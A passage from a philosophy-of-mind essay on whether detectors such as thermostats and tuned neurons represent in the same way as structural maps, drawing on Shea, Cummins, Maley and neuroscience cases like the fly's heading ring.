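This may be a difference in kind, because a device either compares its states or it doesn't. But it is not the difference Ramsey wanted. The fan is little more than two thermostats wired together, and anyone who thinks a thermostat represents nothing will probably think the same of the fan.

Artiga describes a natural case that falls between the heater and the fan. A bee learns to associate yellow with nectar, and a connection forms in its brain between a state for the colour and a state for the food. The connection is useful because the link between yellow and nectar is robust. A bee that learned in a garden where a child had painted the flowers pink would do worse once the paint had gone. So a bee's success depends on a match between a relation in its brain and a relation in the world. But this kind of learning probably doesn't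 require another part of the brain to respond to the strength of the connection.

Artiga thinks that critics and defenders of the distinction disagree partly because they mean different things by "using structure". When critics such as Morgan find structure in every detector, their claim requires only that the match helps to explain why each state occurs at the right time. Defenders mean that success depends on the relations among the states. Shea also requires a component that responds to those relations. The heater seems to meet the defenders' standard but not Shea's.

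### A key to the scrambled states

In reply to the rearrangement test, Nirshberg and Shapiro argue that scrambling the states only hides the resemblance. If the scrambled states still regulate the furnace correctly, they say, the states must be related to one another as the temperatures are, and anyone with the right "key" could see how. Their example, from the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn's work on mental images, treats an area of visual cortex as a grid of 16 cells, four across and four down. Only the four middle cells are active, and they form a square. If the rows of the grid are laid end to end in a single line, the active cells are the 6th, 7th, 10th and 11th, which don't look like a square. Nirshberg and Shapiro argue that the pattern still resembles one, given the processes that operate on the cells.

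They are right about this row. The cell below any cell in the grid is always four places further along the row, so the 10th cell lies below the 6th. These relations exist in the row whether or not anything uses them. A process that moves four places along the row to go down the image is sensitive to them, so the row can be a map with an unfamiliar layout. Even cells scattered at random could form a map if connections joined those that stand for neighbouring points. The rat's place cells are an example, since their positions in the hippocampus do not form a map of the room.

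The scrambled thermostat's key, by contrast, is a list that pairs 3 mm with 14°, 5 mm with 16°, and so on. Such a list exists for all 120 arrangements, so a resemblance that appears only with the help of a list doesn't distinguish one arrangement from another. Shea excludes such resemblances by requiring the relation among vehicles to exist independently of how later processing reacts to those vehicles. Gallistel allows an interpretive code to create the match, but Shea objects that a look-up table would then qualify even if relations among its symbols had no effect on anything.

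The rewired table doesn't contain the whole key. Readings of 2, 3 and 5 mm all turn the furnace on, and nothing in the table marks 5 mm as colder than 2 mm. An engineer could work out the order of the temperatures by watching the strip, but the furnace runs correctly without it. The system can therefore regulate temperature correctly without relating its states to one another as the temperatures are related.

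Nirshberg and Shapiro agree with Shea that the three vervet calls together don't form a map, but they hold that each call on its own resembles the presence of its predator. That resemblance is only a match between two states (call and silence) and two conditions (predator and no predator), and like the dashboard light's match, it cannot fail.

### Order in time

Facchin grants that a strip can work even if its lengths do not follow the order of the temperatures. But he argues that the states of every working detector must match those of its target in their order in time. If a room goes from 14° to 16° to 18° at hourly intervals, the strip must go through its 14°, 16° and 18° states at the same intervals. If the strip goes from its 14° state to its 18° state while the room is at 16°, the thermostat will respond to the wrong temperature. Facchin concludes that every system that relies on detectors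 exploits at least this resemblance.

He supports this by supposing the opposite. If a detector and its target had no temporal relations in common, then whenever the detector returned to a given state, the target could be in any state at all. The detector's state would not make any state of the target more probable than before, so it would not be a detector. The last step is too quick, because a room could be at any temperature while some temperatures were still more probable than others. But a detector that is always right must indeed keep time with its target. Let T(t) be the temperature at time t, let S(t) be the strip's state at that time, and let c assign to each temperature the state that goes with it. If the strip is right at every moment, then for every t:

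S(t) = c(T(t)).

If the system's state correctly indicates the temperature at each moment, its states must follow one another in the same order and at the same intervals as the temperatures.

The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a strip always runs exactly one hour late:

S(t) = c(T(t − 1 hour)).

If the room is at 16°, 18°, 20°, 22°, 20° and 18° in successive hours, this strip goes through the same sequence at the same intervals, but an hour late. It therefore has all the temporal structure that Facchin describes. Yet when the room first reaches 20°, the strip is still in its 18° state and the furnace runs. When the room falls back to 18°, the strip is in its 20° state and the furnace stays off. Facchin similarly claims that vervets' calls must come in the same order as the predators or monkeys will die, but monkeys will also die if the calls come in the right order an hour late.

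If Facchin added that each state must occur at the same time as its condition, he would only be repeating the first equation, which requires only that the detector be right at each moment. His discussion of litmus paper supports this reading. Someone dips the paper in a solution, takes it out and then dilutes the solution. The paper keeps its colour, and Facchin accepts that it now misindicates. When the person dips it again, the match in time returns and the paper indicates correctly. The match in time doesn't explain anything in either case that correct indication leaves unexplained.

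Shea gives an example where structure does something that detection does not. Robert Cummins designed a toy car much like Ramsey's, in which a pin moves along a slot in a card as the wheels turn, and the bends in the slot steer the car round a track. If the pin starts in the right place, it stays in step with the car because distances along the card match distances along the track. Shea points out that if the car constantly detected where it was and moved the pin accordingly, the pin would still stay in step, but the car would no longer be using the distances on the card. Facchin replies to this objection that indication is itself a case of structural resemblance, so there is no real distinction between them. The late strip shows that they are distinct, because it keeps the resemblance in time and still fails.

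A thermostat could be built to use the order of its states in time, but it would have to store the strip's last position and compare it with the present one. It could then start the furnace early when the room was cooling and keep it off when the room was warming. An ordinary strip and contact cannot do this, because at any given temperature the furnace does the same thing whether the room is warming or cooling.

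## Do maps have a better claim to content than detectors?

Some defenders of maps think maps have two advantages over detectors: a map's content helps explain what a system does in a way that a detector's content cannot, and the way a system uses a map's structure can settle what the map represents. Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that detectors do just as well, or just as badly, on both counts.

### Behaviour and success

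If an experimenter stimulates the frog's fly cell with an electrode when no flies are around, the frog still snaps its tongue. The cell's firing causes the snap, and the cell's usual link with flies seems to add nothing. O'Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?*, thinks resemblance avoids this problem. On this view, a thermostat controls the furnace because its strip's curvature follows the temperature, and it would do so just as well if the two varied together without one causing the other. But Nirshberg and Shapiro point out that if someone glued the strip to a rigid material, the furnace would still respond to the strip's curvature, whatever the temperature of the room.

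Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer that resemblance explains success, not just behaviour. A thermostat whose strip is glued in place may heat a room that is already hot. But a frog that snaps because an electrode has triggered its detector also fails, since it catches nothing. In both cases, breaking the link with the world leaves the behaviour the same but ruins the result. O'Brien's imagined strip doesn't separate the cases either, because Dretske defined indication by probability. A strip that reliably kept in step with the temperature would indicate it, whatever the cause. Nirshberg and Shapiro seem right that maps have no advantage over detectors here.

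### A fly, or a fly or a pellet

The frog's cell fires at flies and sometimes at airgun pellets. One could say that it represents flies and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents "fly or pellet" and is always right. Any apparent error can be explained away like this, by adding whatever triggered the cell to its content. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and a theory must solve it to allow for misrepresentation. Dretske does so by appealing to use, since natural selection recruited the cell because it responded to flies, not pellets.

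How the frog uses the cell rules out many contents, but it probably doesn't narrow them all the way down to flies. Where frogs evolved, most small dark moving specks were presumably insects, and most of those were food. A frog built to snap at specks would have eaten much the same things as one built to snap at food, so the cell's history doesn't clearly show which of these it was recruited to detect. If it was recruited to detect specks, snapping at a pellet isn't an error.

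Maps face a similar problem, because a map can fit more than one thing. If another city, Waterbury, had the same layout as Madison, a street map of Madison would fit both cities equally well, though it would surely be a map of only one. Coarser maps fit more things. A sketch showing only the most basic details of a small town might also fit other small towns, an amusement park and the floor plan of an office. The curvature of a thermostat's strip could follow changes in pressure as well as temperature. Anne-Kathrin Koch, in a commentary on O'Brien's paper, adds that a set of mental states whose relations match those among shades of colour might also match a pattern of locations on a plane.

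Nirshberg and Shapiro conclude that defenders of maps must either accept that a map represents everything it fits or use something besides resemblance to determine which of those things it represents.

### Why Cummins accepts the ambiguity

In *Representations, targets, and attitudes*, Cummins accepts that a map represents everything it fits. He holds that a representation's content is intrinsic, meaning that it does not depend on how any system uses the representation. As Ruth Millikan explains in her *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, it follows that a representation equally represents everything isomorphic to it. Cummins then uses the target to explain how error is possible. Suppose a component of a chess program has the function of producing a structure that matches the current position on the board. That function makes the current position the target. If the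 structure matches some other position instead, the program has made a mistake.

Cummins wants to separate content from use because he thinks theories that define content by use cannot explain error properly. *More about Error*, a chapter of his book, distinguishes a representation's accuracy from its effectiveness. A field mouse may survive better with a fast recognition system that often mistakes crows for hawks than with a slower one that makes fewer false alarms. The fast system is less accurate but more effective, which would be impossible if accuracy just meant effectiveness. The argument has less force against Dretske, who can say that natural selection recruited the mouse's hawk state to indicate hawks, even if most of its firings are false alarms.

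If we accept the ambiguity and say that the strip represents temperature and pressure equally, it is also hard to see how its representing temperature could explain what the furnace does. Millikan further objects that even when the target is settled, one can match a structure to it in many ways, and under a suitable matching the chess program's structure could stand for any position. Cummins does not require the matching to be one that the program can use, so a structure could count as correct even though the program broke down when using it. Millikan's own solution is that the right matching is the one that natural selection or learning designed the consumer to use.

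### Letting use choose the target

O'Brien and his co-author Jon Opie choose the other side of the dilemma. They treat representation as a relation among a vehicle, its target and an effect on whatever uses the vehicle. In the mental case, the effect is a change in how the system is disposed to behave towards the target. A thermostat's strip represents temperature rather than pressure because the thermostat heats the air and does nothing about pressure. O'Brien concedes that without this restriction the strip would represent a "motley collection" of everything it matched.

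Nirshberg and Shapiro think this gives up what made resemblance attractive. Its defenders had said that the vehicle's own properties mattered most, whereas Dretske had to appeal to use, but now they appeal to use too. A map of Madison helps people find their way around Madison only if they already know which city it shows, and a bimetallic strip installed in a washing machine will not keep a room at a constant temperature. Nirshberg and Shapiro argue that once the design of the whole system matters this much, a set of detectors would work just as well as the strip.

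### Does a shared solution make them one kind?

Two things can share a problem and its solution without being the same kind of thing. Photographs aren't a kind of name, but both can fit more than one person. A photograph of one identical twin fits the other equally well, and the name "John Smith" fits thousands of men. In both cases, one can often find out who is meant by asking where the photograph or the remark came from.

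Nirshberg and Shapiro say that the parity between maps and detectors is "no coincidence", because the two do not differ in kind. A less ambitious explanation is that any vehicle that corresponds to one thing, whether by probability or by structure, will correspond to others too. Every theory that starts from correspondence then needs something else to narrow the candidate contents, however different the correspondences are. The case for a single kind therefore has to rest on their separate argument about a series of springs.

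The parity may also leave out part of what defenders of maps care about. Ramsey distinguishes what makes something a representation from what fixes its content. In later work he suggested that structure answers the first question and that indication may better answer the second. If so, he could accept everything Nirshberg and Shapiro say about Madison and Waterbury and still hold that maps are representations and detectors are not. Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that a complete theory must answer both questions, and that defenders of maps can best explain what fixes content by appealing to use. Their reply seems right, but it doesn't show that detectors are representations.

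A detector's content also depends more on how it is used than a map's does. Cummins observes that detectors for quite different things might all just light up. The oil light and the door light on a dashboard can be identical bulbs, and only the wiring makes one of them about oil. He calls whatever content the bulb has apart from its wiring "disappearingly small". With a street map, someone has to know that it is a map of Madison, but nobody has to settle separately which streets cross.

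O'Brien makes the stronger claim that once use has picked out temperature as the target, resemblance determines which temperature each curvature represents. This isn't quite right. The strip's five positions, from 1 mm to 5 mm, go with temperatures from 14° to 22° in steps of 2°, but they would match 15°, 17°, 19°, 21° and 23° equally well in order and spacing. A thermometer that always reads a degree too high therefore resembles the temperatures as closely as a correct one does.

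Two fixed points are enough to determine what every length stands for. If 1 mm stands for 14° and 5 mm for 22°, and equal distances stand for equal differences in temperature, then 3 mm must stand for 18°. Five unrelated detectors would need five fixed points. In this respect maps have a better claim to content than detectors, because their structure determines some of what use or correlation would otherwise have to determine case by case. But this advantage comes in degrees, and a two-state device has none of it, because its structure fits either way of pairing its states with conditions.

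### How much a richer map narrows things down

A richer structure fits fewer things. Suppose a map shows only junctions and which pairs of them a road joins directly, and count two layouts as the same if one could relabel the junctions of one to get the other. The number of different layouts rises quickly with the number of junctions:

| Junctions | Different layouts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 11 |
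| 6 | 156 |
| 8 | 12,346 |

A map with two junctions fits every pair of junctions joined by a road, or every pair not joined by one, depending on whether the map shows a road. A map with eight junctions fits only one of the 12,346 possible layouts. A detailed map of Madison would almost certainly not fit Waterbury if Waterbury were an ordinary city.

This narrowing depends on deciding beforehand which relations count. Otherwise any eight objects will match the map, much as the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade matched India. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) traces the worry that such matches are trivial back at least to Newman in 1928. In *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, Shea asks whether structural matches really explain anything even in Millikan's theory, which also relies on biological function. Shea's later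 condition that the relation must matter to the system's task would exclude the pebbles, but it again appeals to use.

Even when the relation and the target are both settled, a symmetrical map can leave it unclear which part stands for what. Imagine a village with a church, an inn, a mill and a school, in that order around a ring road. A map shows four unlabelled dots in a ring and preserves only which places are neighbours. Eight of the 24 ways to pair the dots with the buildings keep neighbours together, because any dot could be the church and the inn could be the next dot in either direction. A visitor who knows which dot is the church might still walk to the school when looking for the inn. Knowing the dots for both the church and the inn settles the rest.

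More detail can remove the symmetry. If the map also shows a lane from the church to a farm, the farm is the only place with a single neighbour. That identifies the church and also the mill, on the opposite side of the ring, but the inn and the school could still be swapped. If the map also preserves the fact that the inn is closer to the church than the school is, only one way of matching the map to the places remains. Millikan argues more generally that two structures can often be matched in more than one way, so some pairs have to be given before the structure can determine the others.

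Yet removing the symmetry does not reveal which village the map shows. If another village has the same layout and distances, the map will fit it just as well. More detail makes such a coincidence less likely, but only something outside the map, such as how someone made it or uses it, can rule it out.

A larger system does not always have fewer accidental matches. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses the claim that different machine-learning models come to organise information in similar ways. It warns that if researchers infer content only from correlation or structural similarity, larger models may seem to agree more just because they allow more accidental matches. A detailed street plan fits very few towns, but someone who can search a whole atlas is much more likely to find a plan that fits.

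## Can a state represent by correlation and by structure at once?

A phone's map with a "you are here" dot seems to represent both by correlation and by structure. The dot marks the walker's position because it moves when the walker moves, much as a detector's state changes with its target. The map shows the surrounding streets correctly because its lines join up as the streets do. Shea's theory gives one sufficient condition for content based on correlation and another for content based on structure. He doesn't look for a single definition of content, because he worries that one broad enough to cover both cases would also cover too much else.

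### Task functions

Both conditions refer to a system's task functions, which are the outcomes it is supposed to bring about. To be a task function, an outcome must meet two requirements. First, the system must produce it robustly, in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. Second, either someone designed the system to produce it, or producing it in the past helped the system's ancestors to reproduce, helped the individual to survive, or taught it to behave that way. Reaching food is a task function of a rat that has learned to get to it from several starting points. Ramsey's firing pin fails the first requirement because it responds to only one input, the trigger.

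Suppose the phone gives spoken directions, which the walker follows without looking at the screen. They get the walker to the station from anywhere in town, even after a wrong turn, as the designers intended. Getting the walker to the station is therefore a task function. (The designers have minds of their own, so this example can't explain where content comes from in the first place, but it does show how the two grounds work together.)

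The phone divides its map into small squares, each standing for 50 m of street. To find a route, it searches outwards from the dot along the drawn streets, one square at a time, and chooses the path that reaches the station first. Suppose the walker is at a hotel. The bridge is 200 m away, and the station is 300 m beyond it. The chapel is only 100 m away, but the station is 500 m beyond that. The path by the bridge is 10 squares long and the path by the chapel is 12, so the phone sends the walker by the bridge.

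### The two conditions

On the first condition, part of a system represents something if its correlation with that thing directly explains how the system performs its task functions. The correlation must also hold for a single reason wherever the system relies on it. Shea imagines a shade of green that indicates harmful bacteria in meat and, by coincidence, a toxin in leaves. Someone who avoided leaves of that colour because of what they had learned from bad meat would be right only by luck.

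The word "directly" rules out many candidates. The dot's position correlates with the walker's position, but also with tiny delays in the satellite signals reaching the phone. The delays help explain the walker's arrival at the station only because they depend on where the walker is, so the dot represents the walker's position and not the delays. By the same reasoning, Shea holds that the frog's fly cell represents flying food rather than small dark specks, because its correlation with specks explains how frogs got fed only if one adds that the specks tended to be food. He accepts that this won't settle every case. A simple robot that returns to its charger might represent the location of a power source, or just of somewhere worth reaching.

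The second condition builds on Shea's notion of an exploitable match between a relation among vehicles and a relation in the world, where the system responds to the first and the second matters to its tasks. If such a match directly explains how the system performs its task functions, the first relation represents the second. On the phone, being six squares apart along a drawn street represents being 300 m apart along a real one.

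The two conditions often work together. The square where the dot sits when the walker is at the chapel stands for the chapel because of that correlation. But the map may show a lane where no phone has ever been, and the lane's squares can still stand for places in it because of how they connect to the rest of the map. Shea makes the same point about a new place cell that has links to other cells but doesn't yet respond to any location.

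### Breaking the dot and breaking the map

Suppose the walker is at the hotel but the dot is stuck at the chapel. The streets are still drawn correctly, and the phone still finds the shortest route from the dot to the station. But its directions start from the chapel, so they are useless to the walker.

Now suppose the dot works, but a mapmaker has swapped the lengths of the two streets that lead to the station. The map shows ten squares from the bridge to the station and six from the chapel. On the map, the path by the chapel takes 8 steps and the path by the bridge takes 14, so the phone sends the walker by the chapel. The walker still reaches the station, but after 600 m instead of 500 m.

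The phone could also give a reminder when the walker reaches the chapel, and it could report how far the bridge is from the station.

| Fault | Reminder at the chapel | Distance from bridge to station | Route from hotel to station |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | works | 300 m (right) | by the bridge, 500 m |
| Dot stuck at the chapel | goes off at the hotel | 300 m (right) | directions from the wrong place |
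| Street lengths confused | works | 500 m (wrong) | by the chapel, 600 m |

Once we settle which squares stand for which places, the reminder depends only on the dot and the distance depends only on the layout. Finding a route depends on both, and on how they fit each other. If the dot were always two squares too far north, and all the streets were also two squares too far north, the directions would still be correct. If the directions are bad, you can't tell from them alone whether the dot or the layout is wrong.

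Sometimes the dot's position is right because of the map's layout. In a tunnel with no satellite signal, a phone could count the walker's steps and move the dot along the drawn street. The dot would stay accurate because it started in the right place, the step count correlates with the distance walked, and distances on the map match distances on the ground. Shea explains the position of the pin in Cummins's toy car in the same way. So a single state can depend on correlation and structure at once.

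### Is structure just more correlation?

One might object that the map's layout is only another correlate. Surveyors drew the lines to follow the streets, so the lines make it more probable that the streets run that way. Shea agrees that most useful structures carry such information, but denies that this is always what makes them useful. A group of neurons might, by accident, cycle through ten stages that match ten stages in a plant's life. An animal could still learn to use the time between the neural stages to work out the time between the plant's stages. A critic could reply that if learning keeps the cycle in use because it matches, then its use is evidence of a match. But the match had to exist before learning could make it informative.

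Responding to a relation isn't enough for structural representation either. When both eyes look at the same object, they turn further inwards the closer it is. Shea supposes that one firing rate represents the angle of the left eye and another the angle of the right, and that the brain uses the difference between the rates to guide a reaching hand. This difference represents the object's distance, which isn't a relation between the directions of the two eyes, so he counts it as representation by correlation. In the fan with one strip indoors and one outdoors, the difference between the strips represents a difference between the two temperatures they stand for. The brain and the fan could use the same subtracting circuit. Only the fan's difference is structural because of what it represents, and nobody could discover that by examining the circuit alone.

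### Thermometers

A thermometer's column is harder to classify. It has many states in a useful order, but only one height at a time. Shea discusses a similar case in the brain, a register in the parietal cortex whose activity rises with the number of things a person sees or hears. In a reply to the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, he groups such states with bee dances, as organized but not structural. That seems right when someone only reports how many dots are on a screen. But people can also judge whether they heard more tones than they saw dots. If the brain does this by comparing two levels of activity, the relation "more active than" presumably represents "more numerous than", and the same kind of state is then part of a structural representation.

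Maley argues that structural representation is just analog representation, so a thermometer qualifies without any comparison. In an analog representation, some physical magnitude rises and falls with the magnitude it represents, within the limits of its resolution. A taller column stands for a higher temperature. A digital display isn't analog, because its lit segments don't increase and decrease in number with the temperature. A column that stood at 12 cm for 0°C, 44 cm for 1°C and 5 cm for 2°C wouldn't be analog either. One could invent a relation that this scale preserves, but it wouldn't be the ordinary order from less to more.

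Maley then extends the argument to more dimensions. The height of a thermometer's column varies over time with the temperature, and the greyness of a photograph varies from point to point with the light across a scene. Thermometer readings from every town, arranged by place, make a weather map. Maley concludes that thermometers, photographs and maps all belong to one type.

This is a good reason to group thermometers with maps, but it doesn't show that all detectors belong with them. It redraws the distinction, grouping a column of mercury with a street map but excluding a digital display. The old distinction also reappears among analog representations. Maley says that an analog representation can preserve the layout of the points and the magnitude at each point. A single thermometer has no spatial layout to preserve. A "you are here" diagram in a shopping mall has a layout, but each marker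 on it is either present or absent. Adding more thermometers therefore adds relations between places, which no single thermometer represents.

Maley and Shea also use different criteria to classify representations. For Maley, a representation's type doesn't depend on how the system uses it, so a thermostat's strip is analog even if it only operates a switch. He also sets aside the question of what makes something a representation. A statue of Nikola Tesla in his office warms and cools with the room, but it doesn't represent the temperature. His thesis therefore can't settle Ramsey's question of whether detectors represent.

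Some of the examples from the brain fit the thesis less well than thermometers do. Maley's examples include cells that fire fastest for a line at one angle, and more slowly as the line turns either way. Their firing rate depends only on how far the line is from the preferred angle, much as the egg detector's response depended only on how far an egg was from 55 g. The rate therefore doesn't rise steadily with the angle, and two different angles can produce the same rate.

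### Is a sentence a structure too?

The phone could have stored its streets as a list of entries such as "hotel to bridge, 200 m" and given the same directions. In his reply to Camp, Shea considers a rat whose brain keeps a similar list of the places it has moved between. He says each entry would be like a little sentence, and such a list wouldn't support his claim that a relation among the rat's place cells represents closeness. Whether the phone has a structural representation would then depend on how it stores the streets.

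Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, denies that the relation between subject and predicate makes a sentence a structural representation. The argument that it does is that in "the orange is round", the subject and predicate stand in a certain relation, and the sentence is true if the orange and roundness stand in a certain relation too. The relation in the world would have to be instantiation, which holds between a thing and a property it has. But if instantiation is something over and above the orange and its roundness, it seems that something further must tie all three together, then something else must tie those four, and so on. Philosophers call this Bradley's regress. Shea avoids it by denying that the link between subject and predicate represents any relation.

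In *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, a commentary on the book, Heemskerk and Piccinini reply that the regress is a problem about properties, not minds. Oranges are round, whatever the right account of that is, and the link between subject and predicate can match whatever links the orange to its roundness. They seem right. The match isn't trivial, since it fails whenever a sentence is false.

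Shea also argues that even if predication were a structure, it would be a very unusual one. On a hiking map, contour lines that are close together always mean a steep slope, so a mapmaker can't use their closeness to show anything unrelated. Predication, by contrast, can combine almost any subject with almost any predicate. Heemskerk and Piccinini answer that this freedom comes in degrees and that predication is just the freest case. Almost anything can be above something else, for example, but fewer things can be inside one another.

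Even if they are right, a drawing still differs from a list of sentences. Someone who draws the hotel, the bridge and the station to scale, in the right directions from one another, has also drawn the straight-line distance from the hotel to the station, while someone who writes down the directions and the other two distances still has to calculate it. Calling both the drawing and the list structural also doesn't make correlation unnecessary, since something still has to connect the word "orange" with oranges.

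### Different grounds in the same vehicle

If Shea is right, the question of whether a state is a detector or a map may have no single answer. The phone's dot is a detector when it triggers a reminder, and part of a map when the phone calculates a route. But the two grounds for content still differ in kind, because one is a correlation between a state and a condition, and the other is a match between two sets of relations. That difference doesn't help Ramsey, since correlation can give a state content without such a match.

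Miłkowski (2017), in *Szaleństwo, a nie metoda* ("Madness, Not Method"), also defends pluralism, against a book by Gładziejewski, who had required that the consumer of a map have no direct contact with the target. Miłkowski imagines a toy car that steers by a built-in map and also has bumpers in case the map fails. Under Gładziejewski's condition, adding the bumpers would stop the map from representing anything, which is hard to believe. Miłkowski suggests requiring only that the consumer not need such contact.

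Miłkowski also points out that Ramsey's types of representation overlap. Ramsey accepts that the inputs and outputs of a computation are representations, and in a computational model these include detectors. Ramsey could reply that detectors don't represent in their role as detectors, but Miłkowski compares this to saying that postmen don't eat lunch because eating isn't one of their duties. The comparison also counts against Morgan. Even if every postman ate lunch and nobody else did, delivering letters and eating lunch would be different activities. Likewise, even if every map were a detector and every detector a map, it wouldn't follow that indicating something and sharing its structure are the same way of representing it.

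## Is a population of tuned neurons a set of detectors or a map?

Most neurons vary their firing rate by degrees, unlike the oil light on a dashboard, which is either on or off. A typical neuron in a monkey's motor cortex, an area that helps to control movement, fires fastest just before the hand moves in one particular direction, and more slowly the further the movement is from that direction. Neuroscientists call such a neuron tuned, and call that direction its preferred direction. A group of neurons with different preferred directions can specify which way the hand will go, but a single neuron can't, because a movement 30° to the left of its preferred direction gives the same firing rate as one 30° to the right. The group's joint activity, taken as carrying a single value, is a population code.

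Each neuron in the group looks like a detector, if a blurry one, but the group as a whole can look like a map.

### Eight neurons

Suppose there are eight neurons with preferred directions 45° apart: 0°, 45°, 90° and so on round to 315°. Let pᵢ be the preferred direction of neuron i. When the hand is about to move in direction θ (theta), the neuron fires at the rate

rᵢ(θ) = 1 + cos(θ − pᵢ),

in whatever units are convenient. For a movement at 0°, the eight rates are 2, 1.71, 1, 0.29, 0, 0.29, 1 and 1.71. For a movement at 45°, they are 1.71, 2, 1.71, 1, 0.29, 0, 0.29 and 1.

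To measure how different two patterns are, subtract one from the other neuron by neuron, square the differences and add them up. For the two patterns above, the total is about 2.34. For any two directions θ and φ, it is

d² = 8(1 − cos(θ − φ)).

This squared distance depends only on the angle between the two directions and grows with that angle. Nearby directions therefore get similar patterns, and opposite directions get the most different ones. The patterns for all directions form a circle of radius 2 in a space with one dimension for each neuron.

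Now suppose the eight detectors don't overlap. Each fires at a rate of 1 for movements in its own direction and is silent for the other seven. Any two patterns then differ in exactly two neurons, so the squared distance is always 2.

| Angle between directions | Overlapping neurons | Separate detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 2.34 | 2 |
| 90° | 8 | 2 |
| 135° | 13.66 | 2 |
| 180° | 16 | 2 |

The separate detectors preserve only whether two directions are the same, like the numbers on football shirts, while the overlapping ones also preserve how far apart the directions are. This result comes from the overlap in what the neurons respond to, so nobody had to design a map to get it. The neurons' locations in the brain don't matter either, because the squared differences add up to the same total in any order.

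Real populations have this kind of structure. In *Recovering stimulus locations using populations of eye-position modulated neurons*, Sereno, Sereno and Lehky (2014) recorded neurons in two areas of monkeys' brains while the monkeys looked at the same target with their eyes at different angles. They then used multidimensional scaling, which arranges points so that the distances between them match the distances between patterns of activity. The arrangement recovered the eye positions from both areas, though more accurately from one than from the other.

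However, many kinds of tuning can produce such an arrangement. *Characteristics of Eye-Position Gain Field Populations Determine Geometry of Visual Space* describes the same procedure applied to model neurons whose firing depended on eye position according to several different mathematical functions. The procedure recovered the positions with every function. Finding a recognisable layout is therefore weak evidence that the brain uses it.

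### What other neurons do with the pattern

One possible consumer treats each pattern as a label unrelated to the others and looks up the response that goes with it. Another lets each neuron pull the response towards its preferred direction, with a strength equal to its firing rate. The vector sum of the eight pulls points in exactly the direction θ.

The second consumer makes characteristic mistakes when a neuron is missing. If the neuron that prefers 90° dies, the arrow for a movement at 90° still points at 90°, because the remaining pulls on either side balance. But the arrow for a movement at 45° points at about 22°, shifted away from the dead neuron's direction.

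In 1988 Lee, Rohrer and Sparks found errors like these in monkeys. They numbed a small patch of the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain whose neurons are tuned to the direction and size of eye movements. The monkeys could still look accurately at the spot the numbed neurons were tuned to, but when they tried to look at nearby spots, their eyes missed in the direction away from it. If each neuron had been a separate detector for one spot, the monkeys should have missed that spot and looked accurately at the others.

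So at least some of the brain's consumers depend on the overlap. But a consumer that adds up pulls is like the proportional heater, which needed the positions of its strip to be in the right order but used only one position at a time. By the standard Shea applies to bee dances, the patterns are therefore organized but not yet a map.

A neuron's responses can also be a poor guide to what it contributes. In Lehky and Sejnowski's shape-from-shading network, units that looked like edge detectors were extracting curvature. Its training images showed smooth surfaces, with no edges to detect. The network is a useful example because Lehky and Sejnowski could inspect all its connections. Its output units were broadly tuned and overlapped, like the eight neurons, so only the pattern across them gave a definite answer.

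Lehky and Sejnowski worked out the role of the apparent edge detectors by examining each one's "projective field", the pattern of its connections to the next layer. The edge cells of the visual cortex may not play the same role, but recording what makes a cell fire can't establish what it detects, or whether its function is to detect anything.

### Holding the eyes still

Some circuits depend on the order of their states because they have to get from one state to the next. One example, which the philosopher Oron Shagrir discusses in *Structural representations and the brain* (2012), is the circuit that holds the eyes in position. When someone glances to the right, a short burst of neural activity moves the eyes at a certain speed. Afterwards, the eye muscles need a steady signal to keep the eyes from sliding back towards the centre. The brain produces this signal by adding up the bursts.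 If the eyes start 5° to the right and move right at 100° per second for a twentieth of a second, they end up 10° to the right, and the steady signal has to be the one that holds them at 10°.

In the models Shagrir discusses, the neurons excite one another just enough to keep their activity at whatever level it has reached. The possible steady levels form a line, and each burst moves the circuit along it. Morgan quotes Shagrir's conclusion that "the state-space of the network mirrors the space of eye positions". Shagrir's later paper *The Brain as an Input–Output Model of the World* (2018) describes a more general assumption behind computational neuroscience, that the relation between a neural system's inputs and outputs mirrors a relation in the world. Here the circuit's output is the running total of its inputs, just as the position of the eyes is the running total of their movements.

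Artiga replies that a match isn't enough, and that something like the rearrangement test still has to show that reordering the circuit's states would make the circuit work less well.

In the model, at least, it would. Suppose activity levels of 20, 30 and 40 hold the eyes at 5° left, straight ahead and 5° right, and the burst for a 5° movement to the right raises the level by 10. If we swap two of the states, so that 30 goes with 5° right and 40 with straight ahead, and rewire the muscles to match, the eyes can still rest in all three positions. But the burst that should take them from 5° left to the centre now takes them to 5° right, and a second burst brings them back to the centre. So the order of the states matters for updating the eyes' position, though not for holding them still.

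There is some evidence that the real circuit works in broadly this way. Biologists have bred zebrafish with light-sensitive proteins in these neurons, so that a flash of light can silence or excite the neurons. A very brief flash shifted the eyes, and the shift outlasted the flash. The states weren't equally stable, since the circuit tends to drift towards the state for looking straight ahead. These experiments changed which state the circuit was in, but not how its states were ordered, so they aren't the test Artiga asks for.

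### The fly's compass

A fruit fly keeps track of which way it is facing by a similar method, and in its brain the match is visible under a microscope. At the centre of the brain is a doughnut-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body, which neurons of one type divide into wedges. In 2015 Seelig and Jayaraman fixed flies by the head and let them walk on a ball inside a virtual-reality arena, while a microscope recorded the activity of these neurons. One patch of the ring was active at a time. As a fly turned, this "bump" of activity moved round the ring, following landmarks when the fly could see any. In darkness, the bump followed the fly's own movements and stayed roughly in place when the fly stopped.

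In every fly, neighbouring slices correspond to neighbouring headings. But the slice that corresponds to a given heading differs from fly to fly, so no slice is a built-in detector for a particular direction.

The fly depends on this order in the dark. Turner-Evans and colleagues (2017) found that other neurons signal how fast the fly is turning, and that their connections with the ring move the bump round it. In a simplified ring with eight slices for eight headings, a turn of 45° moves the bump to the next slice. There are 40,320 ways to pair the slices with the headings. With a distinctive landmark in view, any of these pairings could work, because the sight of the landmark could switch on the right slice wherever it was in the ring. In the dark only 16 could work, because the headings must follow one another round the ring in order. They can start at any of the eight slices and run in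 either direction, provided that the signals for left and right turns are connected to match.

In 2017 Kim and colleagues shone light on one part of the ring in flies whose neurons they had made light-sensitive. A new bump appeared there and the old one faded. After the light went off, the new bump persisted and moved much as a natural one does. The experiment showed that the circuit sustains a single bump by itself, even when the bump's position is wrong, but it showed less about what the rest of the fly's brain does with the bump.

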